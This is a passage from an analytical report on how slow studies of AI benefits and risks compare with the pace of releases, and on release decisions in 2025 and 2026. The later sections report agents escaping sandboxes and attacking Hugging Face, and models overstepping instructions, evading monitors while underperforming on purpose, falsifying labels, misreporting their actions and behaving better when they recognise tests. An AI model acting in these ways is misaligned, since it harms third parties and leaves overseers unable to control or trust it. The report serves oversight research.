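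Companies could publish measures of how fast AI development is moving without revealing their methods. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided between people, data and computation, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how the perplexity of its models had improved during pre-training, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed using the figure to measure and control the pace of development.

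Perplexity is e^loss, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4. At that level, the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely ones. Like loss, perplexity is hard to tie to any particular ability, and it measures only pre-training. If a company used AI to improve its reinforcement learning, its models could advance much faster while their pre-training perplexity stayed on the old trend.

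## How long studies of benefits and risks take

The exact size of Anthropic's speed-up matters most for studies that take about four to eleven months, as several of the best studies of AI's benefits and risks do. Researchers have to recruit people, give AI to some of them but not others, wait while they work, and analyse the results. Companies release better models in the meantime, so the results often describe models that people have already stopped using.

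### Novices in a laboratory

Benchmarks gave early reason to worry that chatbots could help beginners make dangerous viruses. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering questions about a failed experiment is very different from carrying out an experiment.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but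 no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

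These numbers are too small to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's success rate runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's, so AI could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the tasks were much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. By the standard formula, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

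Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, although chance could plausibly explain the gap. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not triple beginners' success, but poor evidence that it made no difference.

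The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily spot the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video shows how to handle equipment. AI seems to help more with work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports substantial gains for novices on eight sets of such tasks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

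The trial is limited evidence even about the models of its time. Participants could use GPT-5 only for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five. They also did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, steps that would make real misuse harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models.

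The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's predictions. Respondents also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. A repeat with newer models could therefore change a deployment decision, if it finished in time.

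### Programmers who won't work without AI

Studies of benefits have an extra problem, which is that people who find AI useful become reluctant to work without it. METR had this problem when it tried to repeat its trial.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the original trial, in which 16 experienced programmers earned $150 an hour working on open-source projects they knew well. They listed real jobs, such as fixing bugs, which took two hours on average. For each of the 246 jobs, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so a small trial could still detect a fairly large effect.

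The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the Cursor code editor. Beforehand, they had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning 38%. A company relying on the experts would have expected AI to speed up the work, when it slowed it down.

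Becker and colleagues cautioned that later models might speed up the same kind of work. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

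METR does not trust these estimates. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each job had taken.

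If programmers hold back the jobs that AI speeds up most, a trial will understate how much time AI saves. Suppose every job takes ten hours without AI. With AI, half of the jobs take eight hours and the other half take two, so AI saves 50% of the time overall. If programmers submit only the jobs that take eight hours with AI, the trial will find a saving of 20%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit, and its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable".

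Studies may therefore take longer as AI improves, even as lead time shortens. METR expects that trials could become more expensive, because working without AI will take participants more and more effort compared with using it. It is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit, but even more of them might refuse to join.

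Surveys don't need a comparison group. For its May 2026 survey, METR questioned 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when experienced programmers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. METR surveyed different people and asked about value rather than speed, so both results may be right. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

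### More code than finished software

Speeding up one task is only useful if it leads to something people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They measured activity before and after programmers adopted AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work by themselves. Adopting all of these tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (finished versions of software) by only 30%.

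Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. Developers were publishing more new apps, but use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not increased in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find them, and the data do not yet show which.

Human work at the later stages explains why the gains shrink. People have to review code, combine it with other people's changes and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for this human work. Let θ be the percentage by which output at the next stage rises when the amount of code rises by 1%. If people put in no extra effort, even unlimited code can multiply the next stage's output by at most

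(1 − θ)^(−1/3).

An elasticity of 0.25 makes the exponent 0.25/(0.25 − 1) = −1/3. With θ = 0.5, the limit is about 1.26, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only about 26%.

An earlier study, *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), used a program that recognises AI-written code to examine over 30 million commits. The underlying data came out seven months later as *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), with an estimate that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised programmers' quarterly output by only 3.6%.

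Demirer and colleagues also did not need volunteers to give up AI. They compared each programmer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because current programmers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately. This is weaker than a randomised trial, since people who adopt a tool may be about to become busier anyway. As a check, they applied the same method to two tools that do not use AI and found very small effects. The method will get harder to use as AI spreads, because more of the programmers from the previous year will have had AI agents too.

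### Studies and releases on one calendar

The table shows when researchers collected their data, when they published, and which stronger models came out before publication.

| Study | AI that people used | Data collected | Published | Stronger models released before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February–June 2025 | July 2025 | Claude Opus 4 |
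| Hong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and others; GPT-5 near the end | 26 June–22 August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| METR's follow-up | Tools of late 2025, including Claude Code and Codex | From August 2025 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| METR's survey | Tools in use around March 2026 | February–April 2026 | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 |
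| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete from 2022, agents from 2025 | Adoption in 2022 and 2025; coding activity to March 2026 | 27 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 |

Hong and colleagues published 13 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was more than three times as long as GPT-5's.

The lead-time formula can also show how early each study would have to start. Rearranged, it gives the factor *K* by which capability grows during a study:

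*K* = 2^(study time / *D*),

where *D* is the doubling time. The next table uses METR's doubling times of 196 and 89 days. Its last column assumes that a decision depends on models reaching a time horizon of eight hours, and gives the horizon at which the study would have to begin to finish by then. Study time runs from the first data to publication, except that for Demirer and colleagues it runs from February 2025, when their data on coding agents begin. Some of the lengths are approximate, because the researchers gave only the month in which they started or published.

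| Study | Study time | Growth, doubling every 196 days | Growth, doubling every 89 days | Horizon at which to start, at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | About 90 days | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 4 hours |
| Becker and colleagues | About 150 days | 1.7 times | 3.2 times | 2.5 hours |
| METR's follow-up | About 190 days | 2.0 times | 4.4 times | 1.8 hours |
| Hong and colleagues | 237 days | 2.3 times | 6.3 times | 1.3 hours |
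| Demirer and colleagues | About 457 days | 5.0 times | 35 times | 14 minutes |

At the slower rate, all of these studies except the last describe models within a factor of about two of those available at publication. At the faster rate, researchers planning a laboratory trial as long as Hong and colleagues' would have to begin when models had only about a sixth of the capability that mattered to have results in time, and many people might still think the risk too remote to justify the cost. The time horizon measures work on computers, so skill at guiding laboratory work may grow at a different rate. The table also leaves out planning and recruitment before data collection, which would make every study longer.

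### Steps that can and cannot be shortened

Hong and colleagues collected their data in 57 days, then took another 180 to publish. If they had reported within 30 days of the last session, the study would have taken 87 days. At the faster rate, capability would have roughly doubled by publication instead of growing more than sixfold. Some of the work was ready, because they wrote their analysis code before they learned which group each participant was in. But an advisory board also had to consider whether publishing the results might help someone cause harm. The team could give a developer or government confidential results sooner, but other researchers could not check them before the developer or government made its decision.

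Researchers can also recruit faster if they keep a standing group of volunteers and an approved study plan. METR already intends to keep observing its pool of programmers. A larger trial costs more but needn't take longer, because 600 people can work during the same eight weeks as 150 if there is enough laboratory space.

Automated grading helps most where people would otherwise have to judge long recordings. Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand to learn how programmers spent their time. An AI system could label such recordings first, and people could then check a sample. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory, machines already counted the cells, and participants got their DNA sequencing results within 24 hours, so faster grading would have saved little time.

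Reusing a study design also saves time by helping researchers choose suitable tasks and sample sizes from the start. Hong and colleagues badly misjudged how hard their tasks would be, and they suggest larger pilot studies or longer trials in future. A team that repeats their trial already knows roughly how many beginners succeed without AI.

But part of a study's length depends on how long the outcome takes to happen. Researchers can't measure how much people use an app in its first three months until those months have passed. Demirer and colleagues tracked programmers for 30 weeks after they adopted a tool. At the faster rate, capability would grow about fivefold in that time.

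A study of whether students learn less when they rely on AI for a year has to last at least a year. A study of harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, also has to last long enough for the harm to develop. Effects on employment take even longer to study, because they appear only after employers have adopted AI and changed how they hire.

Researchers can look for early signs instead, such as changes in job advertisements or in students' weekly work, but they then have to show that these signs predict the later results. Commits would have been a poor early sign of finished software, because they rose six times as much as releases.

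### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Researchers can study some questions about a model's behaviour without recruiting participants. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes the last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Another AI system then checks the new replies for problems, such as disallowed sexual content or lies about using a tool. OpenAI uses the share of replies with each problem to forecast how often that problem will occur after release.

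In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. When a problem's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time.

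Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13, so a single case changes the result by almost eight percentage points. They also cover only types of disallowed content. Across all the problems that changed by that much, including deceptive behaviour, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

Predicting exactly how often a behavior would occur was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real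 product, which they expect to reduce.

Before testing GPT-5.4, researchers predicted that their method would beat the assumption that each problem would stay as common as it was with the previous model. It did not beat that assumption overall. It did better mainly on problems whose frequency changed a lot, which are the ones a company most needs to know about.

The method is fast because OpenAI can reuse the conversations and the automated checks for each new model. The simulated conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests. GPT-5.2 classified almost all of the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of the simulated conversations, roughly the same share as for real conversations.

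Simulated conversations are likely to miss rare harms. OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including it, but a popular chatbot could produce that failure repeatedly.

Old conversations also contain few examples of new uses, however many the company replays. If a model becomes able to run a complicated laboratory project, people will start asking for things they never asked its predecessor. The main test left out file attachments, business customers and programmers who connect to the model directly. In a separate experiment on 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues used another AI system to imitate the tools and files an agent would encounter. A GPT-5.4 model then did no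 better than chance at distinguishing the real sessions from the simulated ones.

Deployment Simulation also measures only what the model writes. A reply may contain sound laboratory advice that a beginner cannot follow, or a medical explanation that leads someone to delay treatment. Replaying the conversation cannot show whether either happens, so the method is a fast substitute for some safety tests but not for trials with people.

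Independent researchers could get a rough forecast without waiting for a company to share its data. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations.

### When a finding applies to the next model

Whether a finding still holds for newer models depends on what caused it. METR's two trials show how quickly a finding about AI's usefulness can go out of date. Programmers in the first trial took longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but ten of them apparently worked faster with AI by the end of the year. The change is uncertain because the tasks and pay differed as well as the models. Still, anyone who relied on the first result to decide whether to give programmers the newer tools would probably have decided wrongly.

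A finding that AI helps usually stays valid longer than a finding that it does not, because more capable successors should help at least as much unless the developer adds safeguards. A finding that a model does not help is much weaker evidence about the next model, especially when the trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit.

OpenAI's data give a rough idea of how often measured behaviour carries over from one model to the next. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the frequency of 11 of the 20 problems changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The old figures remained fairly accurate for the other nine, but a company could not have known which nine without new tests. For a typical problem, the frequency varied more during a single model's deployment than between models, partly because OpenAI updated the model's instructions and people used it differently from week to week.

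Findings about people and organisations can remain true through several generations of AI models. Demirer and colleagues found that every generation of AI coding tools increased the amount of code written much more than the number of releases. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741% and releases by 20%. The figures for one generation would have been wrong for the next, but the pattern was the same because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. If AI takes over that work, the pattern may no longer hold.

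The laboratory trial produced both kinds of finding. The 6.6% success rate in the internet group does not depend on any AI model, so it remains a useful baseline for beginners working under similar conditions. Beginners will probably also keep struggling to learn to handle equipment from written advice until AI systems can watch them work and correct them. The models' mistakes with DNA sequences may not last, and Hong and colleagues note that newer AI tools for biology already make far fewer.

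Researchers could check this without repeating the whole trial. Hong and colleagues kept records of what participants asked the models, so a team could put the same questions to a new model and have experts grade the answers, much as OpenAI replays conversations. The check might take days or weeks. If the new model made the same mistakes, the old result would probably still be a reasonable guide. If the mistakes had disappeared, the team would know the result was out of date, but would still have to test people in a laboratory to learn how many more beginners could succeed with the new model.

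## What developers and testers knew at release decisions in 2025 and 2026

A laboratory trial takes months, and companies have usually made release decisions faster than that. They have relied on automated tests, outside testers who had the model for days or weeks, and their own judgement about questions the tests didn't answer. For several decisions in 2025 and 2026, the companies or their testers published enough detail to reconstruct much of what they knew at the time.

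### Shorter testing at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but sometimes less than a week with newer models. One tester called this reckless because OpenAI ought to be growing more cautious.

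Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them, so OpenAI wanted automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, with experts adding deeper reviews.

This defence is partly right. Testers who already know a model don't need six months to check a modest update, and a computer can rerun thousands of test questions overnight. But automation helps less when a tester sees something odd and has to work out what it means. At least one release that year was also less rushed than the newspaper's report suggests. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint 28 days before the model's release in August.

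Around the start of 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described how companies had justified releases by showing that their models could not do anything very dangerous. For example, a model that failed a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. Buck Shlegeris predicted that this justification would stop working within a year. Some tests were already close to their limit. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access.

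Shlegeris was largely right, since companies released several models in 2025 without being able to rule out that they could help with weapons. A developer whose model no longer scores low on capability tests has to show that its safeguards will hold or that the model will behave well. This takes longer than running a capability test, and it is hard to say when the work is finished, because an attacker may try something no tester thought of.

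### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic took the unusual step of announcing a model, Claude Mythos Preview, without releasing it to the general public. The main concern was the model's skill at breaking into computer systems, which was well above the trend in the British government's tests.

Restricting the release gave testers more time. METR published its estimate of the model's time horizon in May. If Anthropic had released the model normally, the public would have been using it for a month by then.

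The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage research. It had models act as research agents inside an AI company and checked whether they would continue an attempt at sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises interpreting these results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise tests and its scenarios covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

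Keeping a model from the public does little to reduce this risk, because the scenario involves a model working inside the company that built it. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos that spring, as their reports of large productivity gains show. The restriction therefore gave much more time to study the effects of public access than those of internal use.

### Harm before any public release

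Like Barnett and Thiergart, METR warns in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that tests before release come too late for a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control. METR compares AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which need strong security long before anyone uses the results.

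In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during an internal test of their cyber abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the agents were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The harm to Hugging Face came before any decision about offering the more capable model to the public, so the important decision was the earlier one to run it with tools in an environment it could escape from.

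An outside assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol from the same month gave no warning of this danger. On 9 July, the testing organisation Apollo Research concluded that it had found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models, according to *Scheming research*, its summary of its work. That finding may well be correct, but Apollo had looked for strategic deception and sabotage, whereas the agents in July were trying to do well on a test and attacked another company in the process. Apollo had not studied that kind of behaviour, so its assessment was not a general clearance of the model.

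The day before it reported the attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn another internal model. Staff had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it got onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI logged the misbehaviour, improved its safeguards and then let staff use the model again. One employee wrote that the withdrawal had slowed the company's internal progress. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed the episode at least ten weeks after it happened.

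Testing a model means running it, so gathering data can be dangerous. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions during a routine cyber evaluation, which compared two simulated computer networks and involved 122 runs of seven models. On 1 October, AISI described how it had tightened the security of its tests and what work remained. Testers of very capable models now have to build a secure environment before collecting any results, which adds to study time.

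Governments have little power over these earlier decisions. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of internal use, but the reports can stay private and the law sets no minimum standard for the companies' precautions. According to Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, the attack on Hugging Face seemingly would not have counted as an incident that OpenAI had to report.

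### Twenty-seven days before GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had expected a rise in cyber capability. In December 2025, it said it was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg item). Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models at the High level need safeguards before deployment, and models at the more serious Critical level also need them during development.

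On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it, and began releasing the model on 3 September. The release began 27 days after the public warning, although OpenAI's staff had been working with the model for longer than that.

The tests showed fairly clearly what Astra could do. In one, it broke out of a web browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer underneath. In another, it combined several flaws to gain full control of a hardened operating system, according to OpenAI. The security company Irregular ran its own tests on current software and hardware. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, describes large improvements on easy, medium and hard challenges, but Astra solved none in the top category, "Elite". Irregular also praised the depth of testing that OpenAI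 had made possible.

OpenAI chose to release the model in stages. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing a program that shows how to exploit a flaw. A small group of testers got access to more of the model's cyber ability, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more people who defend computer systems.

The published evidence of benefits was less direct. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites top scores on tests of mathematics, computer use and professional work, and says the model had already helped to solve long-standing mathematical problems. These are good reasons to expect Astra to be useful, but benchmark scores do not reliably predict usefulness in practice. On 22 September, almost three weeks after the release, OpenAI also corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions,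 because it had set up the original test wrongly.

### Tests that the model could recognise

It was much harder to establish whether Astra would behave well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes what two outside testers, Apollo Research and AISI, found and could not find.

Apollo had three days to test a nearly final version of Astra and could read its written reasoning on two of those days. In one task, Astra had to label data for research on the welfare of AI models. It falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. Astra falsified no labels in another 20,000 runs in which Apollo's prompt explained the harm that false data would cause.

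These are large samples for three days, so Heidecke was right that automation makes up for some lost time. But the results were hard to interpret because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it thought it was being tested. It did this in 41.1% of samples at one setting for reasoning length, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

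A simple calculation shows how much awareness could matter. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it misbehaves in a share *m* of all test runs and recognises a share *r* of them, then

rate of misbehaviour in real use = *m* / (1 − *r*).

The table applies this to an observed rate of 0.17%.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate in real use |
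|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| 50% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 17% |

If Astra recognised only the tests it commented on, the true rate would be about twice the measured one, still far below GPT-5.6 Sol's. The true rate is uncertain because Astra may have recognised other tests without writing so. Transformer argues that this is a serious possibility because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

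OpenAI's own tests give some support to this worry. When it asked models to control the form or content of their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases of similar length, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to do badly on a test without revealing it, Astra could evade monitors built to catch such behavior. OpenAI acknowledged that it would probably not notice if Astra did this without being told to. But it found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which would limit the deception to tasks that the model can do without writing out its reasoning.

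AISI tested Astra on difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. All the systems were simulated. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise, sometimes inventing false identities to win developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The rate in real use would therefore depend heavily on how carefully customers word their instructions, which nobody could measure before release.

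AISI could not say how far Astra's suspicion that the exercise was simulated had influenced its actions. If the model attacks only when it correctly believes its environment is simulated, the result is much less worrying. But AISI noted that models from other companies had wrongly described real environments as simulated before taking unauthorised actions in them. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI released Astra. On 28 September, 25 days after the release, it reported that Astra carries out such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

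Some later accounts overstate what the testers said. Rodriguez (2026) said in a podcast episode about slowing AI down that the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo said only that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were weak evidence about alignment, and gave no verdict on the safety of the release as a whole. AISI likewise described the limits of two sets of tests.

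OpenAI argued for releasing Astra on the grounds that it behaved better than the model it would replace. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is reasonable because customers without Astra would have kept using an older model. OpenAI also added a system that monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers let it use tools. But a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves, so the harm may not fall by half even if the number of flags does.

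The known problems had declined sharply, and Astra never cheated on a test that recreated the conditions of the July attack. Ryan Greenblatt was unimpressed, because he thought this looked like suppressing particular behaviours one by one without removing whatever caused them. AISI's exercise partly supports him, because it tested a related situation in a new way and found unauthorised attacks. Two OpenAI employees who work on safety also said publicly that they were worried, one that the model's reasoning now reveals less, and the other that Astra might be deliberately doing badly on safety tasks.

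### Pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Rodriguez notes that AI companies almost never do this. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. The company announced on 31 August that it had halted its external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

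OpenAI paused work on its most capable models again in September, after a model in training that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot on the 20th. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but that about two and a half hours passed before the training run stopped. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and the use of tools for those models. The suspension lasted 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control room that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but it doesn't shorten the time someone needs to understand the alarm and give that order.

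The same month, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In the company's tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was also less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence, which makes a model more useful, and staying within the user's limits.

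Of these decisions, this is the clearest case of a test changing a planned release. OpenAI measured a problem in a finished model before release and held the model back. It did not have to predict a jump in capability or wait for evidence of harm to customers. The case is less informative about outside scrutiny because the decisive tests were OpenAI's own.

### Reviews before each stage

On 18 November, OpenAI described its new procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The procedure divides a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage, and OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

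OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave during training, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It tests the isolation by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model is in internal use, it may have access to the internet, staff messages and the company's code, so safety depends more on the model's own behaviour.

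OpenAI wants to move the first decision even earlier. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, partly because each new level of capability brings complications that nobody has studied.

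Earlier reviews leave more time to act on a bad result, but they require researchers to produce evidence sooner. A company that must justify continuing a training run cannot wait for a trial of the finished model. It has to rely on forecasts, tests of checkpoints and how its previous model behaved.

Outside testers may now be able to start earlier too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November to give Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to checkpoints, source code, training data and staff. METR will make two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. With months inside the company, testers could answer questions that they could not answer in three days with a nearly finished model. How much this helps will depend on whether they report before OpenAI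 decides whether to release a model, and on how much they may publish.

### Which cases become public

This section covers only a handful of decisions, most of them by one company. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also released models in 2025 and 2026, but this report has far less information about how they weighed the evidence. There are too few cases here to estimate how often companies release models too soon.

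Most of the details also come from the companies themselves. Business Standard notes that much safety testing still takes place inside the firms that build the models. On the day OpenAI released Astra, its system card described what Apollo and AISI had found. To its credit, OpenAI included many unflattering results, but it also decided what to ask the testers and how long they had.

Publicity also affects the selection. Journalists write about attacks, cancelled releases and worried employees, while adequately tested releases and unannounced delays attract little attention. Some failures stay hidden too. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If that figure is even roughly right, outsiders had heard of only a small share of them. OpenAI has yet to answer the claims in court.

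### Whether a company can afford to wait

A company can always gain time to study a model by holding it back, and OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. Rodriguez argues that such restraint is unstable because each week a company waits, its rivals can release better models and win over its customers, investors and researchers. In September, the month OpenAI suspended its most advanced work, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

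Since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections. Rodriguez reads this as permission to cut corners when somebody else does. She leaves out a condition, reported by The Decoder, that the change must not increase the overall level of risk, though OpenAI itself would judge whether that condition had been met.

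Rodriguez also thinks the disadvantages of waiting will grow as AI does more of the research. OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for each day of work its human researchers do. If a rival automated all of its research, a company that paused for a month could fall several months behind.

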